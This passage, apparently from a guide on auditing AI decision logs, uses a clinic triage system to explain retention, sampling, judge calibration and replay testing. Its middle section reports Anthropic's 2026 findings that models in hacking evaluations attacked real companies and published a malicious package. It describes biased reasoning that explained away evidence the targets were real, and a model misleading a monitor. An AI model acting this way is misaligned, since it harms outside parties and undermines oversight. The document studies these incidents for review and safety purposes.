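Some harms and breaches of the law take years to discover. The amended AI Act gives the AI Office five years to act against an infringement by an organisation that it supervises directly. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to show that it complied.

But each year adds 3.65 million messages, many of which describe illnesses, pregnancies or family troubles. After ten years, a single theft could expose 36.5 million messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act leaves these rules in force, with narrow exceptions. The details may change, because Arthur Cox notes that the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed its position on a proposal to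 simplify data protection law.

Leaving the messages in the health-record system already reduces the danger. The clinic can reduce it further by separating all content (what the patient and the model wrote) from metadata (facts about the decision, such as times, routes and rule versions).

| Store | What it holds | Who can read it | When the clinic deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record system | Messages, replies and saved medication lists | Staff treating the patient, and investigators with a stated reason | At the end of the retention period for medical records |
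| Decision log | Metadata, pseudonyms and hashes | Auditors and reviewers | At the same time as the message |
| Key table | The patient or employee behind each pseudonym | Two named members of staff | At the same time as the message |
| Monthly statistics | Counts without identifiers | Anyone at the clinic | Not fixed |

An auditor could see from the decision log alone that C7 now triggers 140 times a day instead of 200. The auditor would need the messages to find the 60 patients, and the clinic would need the key table to phone them. Fully anonymising the data would therefore be a mistake while patients may still need help, because nobody could contact them.

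Redaction, which removes names and other personal details, is useful for copies that leave the health-record system, such as examples for training staff. A program that removes surnames may also remove "Parkinson" and "Crohn" from the names of diseases. It may still leave enough to identify a patient, such as a rare condition and the name of a village. The redacted copy needs its own hash because the original's hash does not match it.

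The clinic can delete a patient's message without breaking the hash chain that reveals tampering, because the log entry holds only a hash of the message, not its text. The clinic should add a random string (a salt) to the text before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short message such as "I need my repeat prescription", hash the guess and see whether it matched. The clinic should delete the salt together with the message. When the metadata also reaches the end of its retention period, the clinic can close the old chain, keep its final hash and delete all the entries from that period at once. A new entry should record who authorised each deletion, so that an investigator can distinguish it from tampering.

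The clinic should also record who reads the log. An investigator who searches for "tight chest" may see hundreds of patients' messages, so the access log should record the search terms, the number of results and the reason for the search. The amended AI Act has similar requirements for organisations that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in a high-risk system. They must control and document access, use pseudonyms where the data is needed, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The clinic would have to meet these conditions if it collected patients' ethnicity to check whether C7 missed more messages from one group than from another.

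Some AI suppliers sell services with zero data retention, under which they don't store a customer's requests or the model's answers after responding. This protects patients because the supplier has no stored messages that somebody could steal, but the supplier also can't tell the clinic later what the model received. If the clinic's software saves only the final route, nobody has a record of the input. The duty to keep logs doesn't help then, because it covers only logs under an organisation's control.

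The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If the clinic buys its routing system from a company that uses another company's model, the clinic should therefore find out before signing who will keep the inputs, the model's exact version and any refusals. If the model's supplier retains no data, the routing company or the clinic has to save all three as each message is processed.

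## Reviewing past decisions

A retrospective review is a planned search of past decision records for errors or harm. The clinic's investigator started with one complaint, but the same fault affected patients who never complained. The clinic can find them only by searching the log. Logs usually contain far more records than anyone can read, so reviewers have to choose which ones to read and estimate how many errors remain in the rest.

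### The steps of a review

Suppose the clinic learns about the fault in C7 a week after version 14 went live. During that week the system sent 49,420 messages to the routine route. The clinic can count these from its log, but it doesn't yet know that 420 of them were about chest symptoms. Its review could have seven steps.

1. State the question precisely enough for two reviewers to agree on what counts as a case. "Did the system work properly?" is too vague. A better question is which messages about chest symptoms took the routine route under version 14.
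2. Define the population, which is every record that could contain a case. Here it is the 49,420 routine messages whose records carry the hash of a configuration with version 14. Selecting them by date would be riskier, because one server might have loaded the new phrases later than another.
3. Screen the population cheaply. A program can search every message for version 13's phrases within seconds. It flags 420.
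4. Read the flagged messages. At a minute each, this takes a clinician seven hours. The clinician should arrange help for patients who may still be in danger as soon as their messages come up, without waiting to finish the list.
5. Read a random sample of the 49,000 messages that the program did not flag, in case version 13's phrases also had gaps.
6. Estimate from this sample how many cases the screen missed.
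7. Report the result, and correct the fault, its effects on patients and any earlier statement that turns out to be wrong.

The fifth and sixth steps are easy to skip, because by then the clinic has found a cause and has a list of patients. But the list could miss a patient who wrote "it feels like an elephant is sitting on me", because that message might match neither version's phrases.

Suppose clinicians read a random 3,000 of the 49,000 messages and find no cases. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which still allows for up to 49 missed patients.

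Finding nothing in a smaller sample of 300 messages would be much less reassuring, because the rate could still be as high as 1%. That would mean 490 missed patients, more than the screen found. The larger sample takes 50 hours to read. If it contained three cases, the best estimate would be 49 missed patients, with a 95% range of about 10 to 143. These estimates assume that the sample is random and that the readers recognise every case they see.

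### Choosing which records to read

This review began with a complaint, so the clinicians knew what to look for, but routine reviews have to find faults nobody suspects. The table compares three ways of searching the same week's routine messages.

| Type of review | Messages read | Misrouted messages found, on average | What the clinic can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 892 | 7 or 8 | The rate of any kind of error |
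| Risk-weighted sample | 892 | 33 | The rate of any kind of error, after weighting |
| Triggered by the complaint | 420 | 420 | The extent of this fault only |

A random sample can reveal errors nobody thought to look for, but it is inefficient when errors are rare. If the clinic read 100 of the week's routine messages, the chance of seeing at least one of the 420 would be 57%.

In a risk-weighted sample, reviewers read a larger share of the records that seem dangerous. Suppose 4,420 of the messages come from patients over 50 and mention pain, pressure or breathlessness, and 320 of these were misrouted. The other 45,000 messages include the remaining 100 misrouted ones. If reviewers read one in ten of the high-risk messages and one in a hundred of the others, they will find on average 32 misrouted messages among the high-risk ones and one among the rest.

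The reviewers then have to undo the weighting. The raw rate is 33 out of 892, or 3.7%, which is more than four times too high. To correct it, they weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, which gives an estimate of 32 × 10 + 1 × 100, or 420 cases, and a rate of 0.85%. They can do this only if they recorded the chances when they drew the sample. The estimate is also unstable, because the low-risk sample has a 37% chance of containing no cases, which would reduce the expected total to 320.

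The clinic shouldn't use the model's confidence to decide which messages are risky, because that confidence was also high in the case of the woman with pressure behind her breastbone.

A review triggered by an incident can find nearly everyone affected by a known fault, but it can't show how common other faults are. The Decoder reported that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. METR would prefer independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, these investigations.

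### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic carried out a very large review of this kind. The company tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts, which record what its models wrote and did, for cases where a model had reached the real internet.

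Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search. Staff began on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. They reviewed 141,006 runs, and six of these contained an intrusion:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.
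- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.
- In one run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems.

According to their prompts, the models had no internet access. But Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had misconfigured them and left them connected, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. The earliest of these incidents was in April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

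The search had also missed an incident. Anthropic said in September that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine.

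This looks like a mistake in the second step of the procedure. Anthropic had meant to search the transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. But the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments were connected, so their beliefs were a poor guide to where to search. It would have been safer to search every run in every environment Irregular had built, whether or not anyone thought it was connected. The clinic would make the same mistake if it searched only the messages handled by servers its technicians believed were running version 14.

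An organisation that deleted its records after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, would have had no January transcript to find in August.

### What the wider scan can rule out

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

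The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, could give the impression that the scan discovered those four.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the scan. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. The scan's designers also knew what those four looked like.

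The scan makes it unlikely that these transcripts contain many other serious intrusions with visible web addresses. It can't rule out intrusions without visible addresses, or ones that Claude read and misjudged. In a later test, for example, Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Milder incidents may also exist, since Anthropic's conclusion covers only those of similar or worse severity.

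A company's own scan also cannot cover tests that other organisations run and record. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for these tests.

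The rule of three shows why reading a sample would add little here. The first stage left about 471.8 million transcripts unescalated. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of them and found nothing, the rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, as at the clinic, but in this population that would be some 472,000 cases. This is an upper limit and doesn't suggest that hundreds of thousands of intrusions exist. To lower the limit to 1,000 cases, reviewers would have to read about 1.4 million transcripts and find nothing. A clean sample of a few thousand is therefore almost no evidence about very rare events in a very large log.

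Reviewers would make better use of their time by testing the screen. They could plant 300 artificial transcripts that show internet access in many different ways. If the first stage escalated all 300, the rule of three would put its miss rate for transcripts of that kind below 1%. Real incidents may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so some of the planted transcripts should have no obvious web address.

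### Why Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mainly because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real.

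On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on the model's statements. The new assessment compared those statements with other evidence.

In one experiment, researchers took each response that Mythos 5 had received from another computer during the run and showed it, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, while the model clearly did so in its reasoning for about 1% during the original run. The model could evidently recognise such evidence, but during the task it explained this evidence away or ignored it in its reasoning.

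The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed what it had seen. When they added signs of a real system, the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, these doubts should have changed the model's actions more. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

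The encouraging sign from July was also weak. When researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The transcript had recorded just one of several possible outcomes, and apparently an unusual one. Reviewers face the same problem when they draw conclusions from a single record of any system whose output varies between runs.

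Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task despite possible harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and still says the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has not studied the January incident in the same depth.

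METR is supposed to provide an outside check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026, so the corrected interpretation is still Anthropic's account of its own models. Two other METR publications could be mistaken for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the Risk Report. METR's study of 5 November concerns how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

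### Correcting a judge's count

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or classifies logged cases. Anthropic used language models to classify many of the results in its assessment. An LLM judge can read every record, but its error count is usually wrong because it misses some real errors and flags some harmless cases.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless records that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true rate of cases and *q* is the share of records flagged, then

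*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the real cases that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the clinic's judge reads 10,000 old routine messages and flags 4% of them as needing a nurse or doctor. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.98, the true rate is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. The table shows how the 400 flagged messages divide.

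| | Needed a nurse or doctor | Correctly routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 205 | 195 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 9,549 | 9,600 |
| Total | 256 | 9,744 | 10,000 |

Almost half of the flagged messages are false alarms, and the judge misses 51 real cases. The corrected rate estimates how many cases exist, but people still have to read the messages to find them.

When cases are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the estimate would halve to 1.3%, and at 0.96 it would be zero. Changing the sensitivity to 0.70 or 0.90 would move the estimate only to 2.9% or 2.3%. To measure the specificity, clinicians have to check the judge's verdicts on messages they consider routine. Even 1,000 such messages leave a margin of about 0.9 percentage points on the specificity, so the true rate could be from 1.4% to 3.7%.

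The judge's errors matter less when reviewers compare two groups. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, the difference between the shares it flags equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.78 here. The judge therefore understates the difference but gets its direction right, apart from chance. This supports Anthropic's decision to trust comparisons between its experimental conditions more than absolute rates from a single classifier. The argument fails if the judge is easier to mislead in one condition than in the other.

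### Calibrating a judge with clinicians

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how far an LLM judge differs from clinicians in assessing medical safety. They used 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, and 108 from ASCENT, a public collection. They replayed each case in stages, and AI systems had to choose tests, treatments and next steps using only the information available at that stage. Seven systems worked on the Chinese hospital's cases and four on the others.

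The judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the potential harm of every decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Chen and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or 3 as potentially unsafe. They then sampled 300 of the 1,289 complete sequences of decisions for people to rate. They sampled more heavily from the groups in which the judge had found problems, and recorded each sequence's chance of selection so that they could correct for this later.

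Three people from a group of ten with clinical backgrounds independently rated each of the 1,372 decisions in the sample, and the middle rating became the reference. Senior physicians decided the cases with large disagreements. They also reviewed a random 10% of the rest to check whether the referral rule was missing cases they should have seen.

The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% potentially unsafe. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.21. These numbers imply that the judge and the clinicians agreed on about 60% of decisions, and that the judge flagged about 72% of the decisions the clinicians rated potentially unsafe and about 43% of those they rated safe.

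The clinic therefore can't assume that its judge has a specificity of 0.98, or borrow a figure from someone else's study. Judging whether a patient's message needs a nurse may be easier than rating the potential harm of a hospital treatment, but the clinic has to measure the judge's specificity on its own messages.

Chen and colleagues calculated their main results from the clinicians' ratings, weighting each sampled sequence by the inverse of its chance of selection. They didn't adjust the judge's count with the formula for sensitivity and specificity. The judge's labels helped them choose which sequences the clinicians would read, so the judge's errors could make the estimates less precise but not biased.

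In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the sequences that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. The most common failure in the hospital's cases was leaving out an urgent action. A review that checked only the final diagnosis would have missed the potentially unsafe decisions in all of these sequences. Similarly, a clinic that looked only for patients who went to hospital would miss those who were routed wrongly but came to no harm.

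These percentages describe what could have happened, because no patient received care based on the systems' decisions. The clinicians' ratings are also an uncertain standard. In a pilot, all ten raters judged the same 50 errors but agreed little on whether the potential harm was at least moderate (kappa 0.16). The senior physicians who settled disagreements were co-authors and had helped define the criteria.

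### Hindsight and the model's answer

A reviewer who knows that the woman with pressure behind her breastbone went to hospital will probably find her message obviously urgent, though the same words might have seemed less alarming at 09:12 on 4 March. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by an outcome its maker could not have known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an experimental study of it in 1975, and in 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney examined how outcomes affect physicians' judgements of whether care was appropriate.

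The judge and the clinicians in the study by Chen and colleagues all knew the patient's final diagnosis, because it helped them to recognise dangers that the systems had overlooked. The judge's instructions contained four rules to limit hindsight bias:

- Assess each decision on the evidence available at the time.
- Accept any alternative that is clinically defensible.
- Do not penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supported it.
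- Rate the harm as moderate or severe only if a credible clinical consequence for that patient would follow, and not merely because of a disagreement about the diagnosis.

The clinicians also rated the decisions in time order and never saw later evidence. These precautions probably helped, but a rater can't forget the diagnosis. The clinic can go further because its question is simpler. It can mix the woman's message with 19 others from the same morning, hide what happened to all 20 patients, and ask clinicians to choose a route for each. If most of them choose "urgent clinician", the routine route was an error by the standards of the time. If most choose "routine", the clinic may need a cautious rule because the danger is hard to see. After recording their answers, reviewers can learn the outcome to assess the harm.

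Seeing the model's answer first can bias a reviewer too. Chen and colleagues cite research in which wrong AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and a deployment in African primary healthcare where 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation. A reviewer who sees "routine, 0.91" in a record, or sees that a colleague accepted the draft, may start looking for reasons to agree.

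To avoid this, the clinic should show reviewers only the information the system had, which was the message and the medication list as of 09:12, and reveal the system's route after they have chosen their own. It should also hide the judge's flags and mix flagged and unflagged messages so that reviewers can't guess which were flagged. Chen and colleagues never showed their clinicians the judge's ratings or told them which system had made a decision. Anthropic's researchers similarly showed copies of Mythos 5 the evidence without the original reasoning, and the result was quite different from the account in the transcript.

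### Reporting and correcting

The clinic's report should state the question, the population, what the population excluded, how many records people read, and the estimated number of missed cases with its range. Anthropic's July count of three incidents was correct for the transcripts it had searched, but a reader could easily have taken it for the total. When a later finding changes a conclusion, the clinic should publish the correction with the original report so that readers can see what changed and why.

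The people affected shouldn't have to wait for the final report. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes made over the previous month, including more thorough monitoring, better-protected test environments and requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

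Organisations have an incentive not to review their logs. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, and that Anthropic's account shows how expensive it can be to find out. An organisation that never searches its logs saves that expense and has less to report. Routine reviews on a fixed schedule would help, because managers wouldn't have to decide each time whether to look for incidents.

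Corrections need checking as well. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took 150 cases in which a system had made its first error and gave the system different kinds of feedback. Telling the system only that its decision was rejected resolved 24.8% of the errors by the next stage, while explaining the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6%. But 30.2% of these detailed corrections were followed within two stages by a new and unrelated unsafe problem, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. This may be partly because systems kept relying on a correction after newer evidence had made it out of date.

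Restoring version 13 of C7 would immediately protect the clinic's next 60 patients, but it would also remove any phrases added in version 14 that patients now use. To check for such phrases, the clinic would need to run both versions of the list on its logged messages.

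## Testing a change against logged cases before release

Running both lists of phrases on the logged messages is an example of replay, which means rerunning logged cases through an old or new version of the system to compare the outcomes. The clinic can use replay to test a change to a model, prompt, rule or threshold before it affects any patient. This is the closest a log comes to preventing harm, but it works only if the clinic stops the release when the results are bad. If the clinic had replayed a few thousand old messages through version 14 of C7, staff could have found the missing phrases while version 13 was still in service.

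### Choosing the cases and the release rule

Suppose the clinic draws 5,000 recent messages at random to estimate how often the change alters a route. If one message in 10,000 describes an overdose, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none. The clinic therefore adds every message it knows it misrouted and a set of rare high-risk messages, such as those about overdoses and strokes. It reports the results for the added messages separately, because mixing them with the random sample would distort the rates.

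The clinic should also decide in advance which results would block the release, because people who have seen the results and want the new version can usually find a reason to accept them. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe such a procedure at Nubank, a bank that uses AI agents for customer support. Its staff state what each change should improve and fix the pass criterion before they test it. The clinic's rule might have three conditions:

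- Every message from a known failure takes the route that clinicians have since chosen for it.
- No message loses an urgent route that a safety rule gave it, unless two clinicians agree that the old route was too cautious.
- In the random sample, moves to a less urgent route don't outnumber moves to a more urgent one by more than chance would explain.

### Freezing the inputs

Each logged message needs to be replayed with the material that accompanied it at the time. The woman with pressure behind her breastbone has been to hospital since she wrote, so a model that read her current health record would have information that the original model couldn't have had. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, recommends freezing everything that went into the model's context, including retrieved documents, memory, the list of tools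 and the policies. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, is not enough, because somebody may have updated a record the model reads, such as a medication list.

The replay must also use the same settings as the original run, and the log may have recorded them incorrectly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined logs that gave the temperature as zero for Anthropic's models. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The requests had left the setting out, so the models had run at the supplier's default, and replaying those cases at zero would not have reproduced the original conditions.

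### Running the old version twice

A model may answer the same message differently from one run to the next, so the clinic first needs to know how often the old version's answers vary. Khatchadourian's records include three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 on each of 50 invented compliance alerts, which it had to escalate, dismiss or investigate. The three decisions matched for 41 alerts, or 82%. If somebody had edited the prompt between runs, they could easily have blamed the edit for the differences in the other nine.

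The number of runs per case affects how often they all agree. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). Eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time, although the model is the same. The clinic should therefore run both versions the same number of times on each case when it compares their stability.

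Runs can also reach the same decision but take different actions. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Sonnet 4 was given a trading record with a negative price. It chose to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it called the tool that escalates a problem to a person only in the first. The clinic should compare drafts and tool calls as well as routes.

Suppose the clinic runs version 13 twice on the 5,000 messages, and 30 of them change route between runs, 15 in each direction. The clinic will judge version 14 against this background variation.

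The clinic should also compare these runs with the decisions in the log. If the reruns resemble each other but not the original decisions, something about the replay differs from the live system. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which replayed past conversations to predict how GPT-5.4 would behave. The replays predicted that a fault called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, would occur 1.7 times in 100,000. After release the rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. The paper attributes the error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the live service.

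### Comparing the versions case by case

The clinic now runs version 14 on the same 5,000 messages. Compared with version 13, it sends 45 messages to a less urgent route and 15 to a more urgent one. No messages move to or from "person only", which has no place in the order of urgency. About 30 of the 45 contain wordings that version 14 lost, which is the number expected from a fault that affects 60 messages in 10,000. The other 15 or so, and the 15 that moved to a more urgent route, match the background variation.

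The clinic can test whether 45 against 15 might be chance with a method that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 4,940 messages that kept their route. If the new version had no tendency in either direction, each of the 60 changed messages would be like a coin toss, and about 30 would move each way. The standard deviation of that number is √60/2, or 3.87. The actual count of 45 is 15 above the expected 30, which is 3.87 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance. With *b* moves in one direction and *c* in the other, it simplifies to

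(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15

Chance would produce a statistic this large only about once in 10,000 times.

| Comparison | Less urgent | More urgent | McNemar's statistic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 13 with itself | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Version 13 with version 14, running the model again | 45 | 15 | 15 | About 0.0001 |
| Version 13 with version 14, using stored model outputs | 30 | 0 | 30 | Below 0.0000001 |

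The test in the last row is possible because C7 is a coded rule that acts after the model. The clinic can apply both lists of phrases to the model's logged outputs, which removes the background variation and costs almost nothing. Testing a change to the model or the prompt requires new outputs.

McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between moves up and moves down. If 200 messages moved each way, the statistic would be zero even though 400 patients had new routes, some possibly dangerous. The test can also miss a real fault in a small sample. With 500 messages instead of 5,000, the clinic would expect about 4.5 moves down and 1.5 up, which gives a statistic of 1.5 and a *p* of 0.22, so version 14 would probably meet the third condition of the release rule. The clinic should therefore fix the sample size in advance as well.

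### Judging the disagreements

A move to a less urgent route may be a correction, so clinicians need to read the 60 messages without knowing which version chose which route. This takes an hour at one minute per message. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one a harmful flip and the reverse a helpful flip. It also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which would be easy to overlook.

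An LLM judge would be a poor substitute for an hour of a clinician's time because it adds its own variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models reversed some verdicts when trials were repeated, even at temperature zero, with flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9%.

The model's scores can help clinicians decide which messages to read first. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* measured how slight edits to French questions changed the answers of six models. Depending on the model and the strength of the edits, between 63% and 97% of the harmful flips came from the quarter of cases where the model's top two answers had the closest scores. Ordinary variation at the clinic will probably also occur mostly in close cases. If a message changes route even though the model scored "routine" at 0.91 both times, the change is more likely to come from a changed rule.

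Suppose the clinicians conclude that version 14 is wrong about all 30 messages that lost C7's protection, and that the other 30 changes are half improvements and half errors. If version 13 routed 4,750 of the 5,000 messages correctly, version 14 routed 4,720 correctly. Accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.4%, a drop few managers would notice. If the clinic had tested the two versions on separate samples of 5,000, chance would produce a gap this large about 18% of the time. A paired comparison, which runs both versions on the same messages, is much more sensitive because it removes the differences between messages.

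The fall in overall accuracy is small because only about 100 of the 5,000 messages concern chest symptoms. The share of these messages that reach the urgent clinician drops from 100% to 70%. The clinic should report accuracy for each dangerous type of message as well as overall.

Version 14 meets the first condition of the release rule, because the clinic had no earlier failure involving these phrases. It fails the other two, so it would not have gone live.

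### Whether exact re-execution is possible

Some systems are meant to reproduce logged runs exactly, which would allow more than a statistical comparison. *ACAR* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a program that asks a fast model the same question three times and brings in more models if the answers differ. For every run, the program records the random seed, a hash of the prompt template, the models' identifiers and a fingerprint of the environment. The paper claims that rerunning the program with identical inputs produces identical outputs, but it reports no test of this.

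Kumaresan's own results make the claim doubtful. The experiments used supplier-hosted models at temperature zero, yet the fast model's three answers agreed on only 32.9% of 1,510 tasks. Some of the disagreement is superficial, because two programs can differ in wording and do the same thing. But even on multiple-choice questions, the three answers agreed only about 42% of the time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to make a model's output repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of addition. The calculation for a patient's message could therefore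 differ slightly because the supplier had more customers at that moment.

The researchers asked one model for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the standard calculations with ones that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the replacement calculations increased the time for a set of requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

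An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can get identical outputs from identical requests if it accepts slower answers and keeps the same hardware and software, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs, and offers a seed and a system fingerprint to help customers track such changes.

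The effect on the clinic may be modest. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical variations matter little when a token's probability is near 0 or 1 and much more when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers are also less likely to change than long ones. A route is a very short answer, so most messages will probably keep the same route, while the wording of the drafts will vary more.

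The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) can repeat an old decision exactly without running the model, because it stores every response from a model or tool and supplies the stored response during replay. This lets an investigator reconstruct what happened on 4 March, but it can't show how a new model would answer. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that even an investigation should aim to reconstruct the change of state and the decision to accept it, not the same sequence of tokens. The clinic can likewise require the right route but allow different wording.

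### What replay cannot show

Logged cases can't show how patients would react to a new version. Friendlier drafts, for example, might lead patients to write to the clinic about chest pain when they would previously have called an ambulance. In a longer exchange, the patient's second message answered the old version's reply, so it may make no sense after the new one. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing only the next response in each conversation. They say that preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions, but they were predicting the model's misbehaviour, not what users did next.

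Logged cases may also differ from future ones. Messages from July mention few winter infections, and a clinic that opens a maternity service will receive questions it has never logged. Williams and colleagues measured this effect for GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations from before and after its release under the same conditions. The largest error from the change in conversations was about 2.5-fold, compared with the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. They caution that this doesn't show how replay would perform after a larger change, such as giving the model new abilities, and suggest using the most recent conversations available.

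Replaying cases with live tools can have real effects. If the clinic's system could book appointments, a replay would book thousands of them. Supplying the logged tool responses instead works only while the new version makes the same requests, because the log has no responses to new ones. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the files from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, given a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. Even a convincing simulation doesn't test the real booking software, and Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their simulations.

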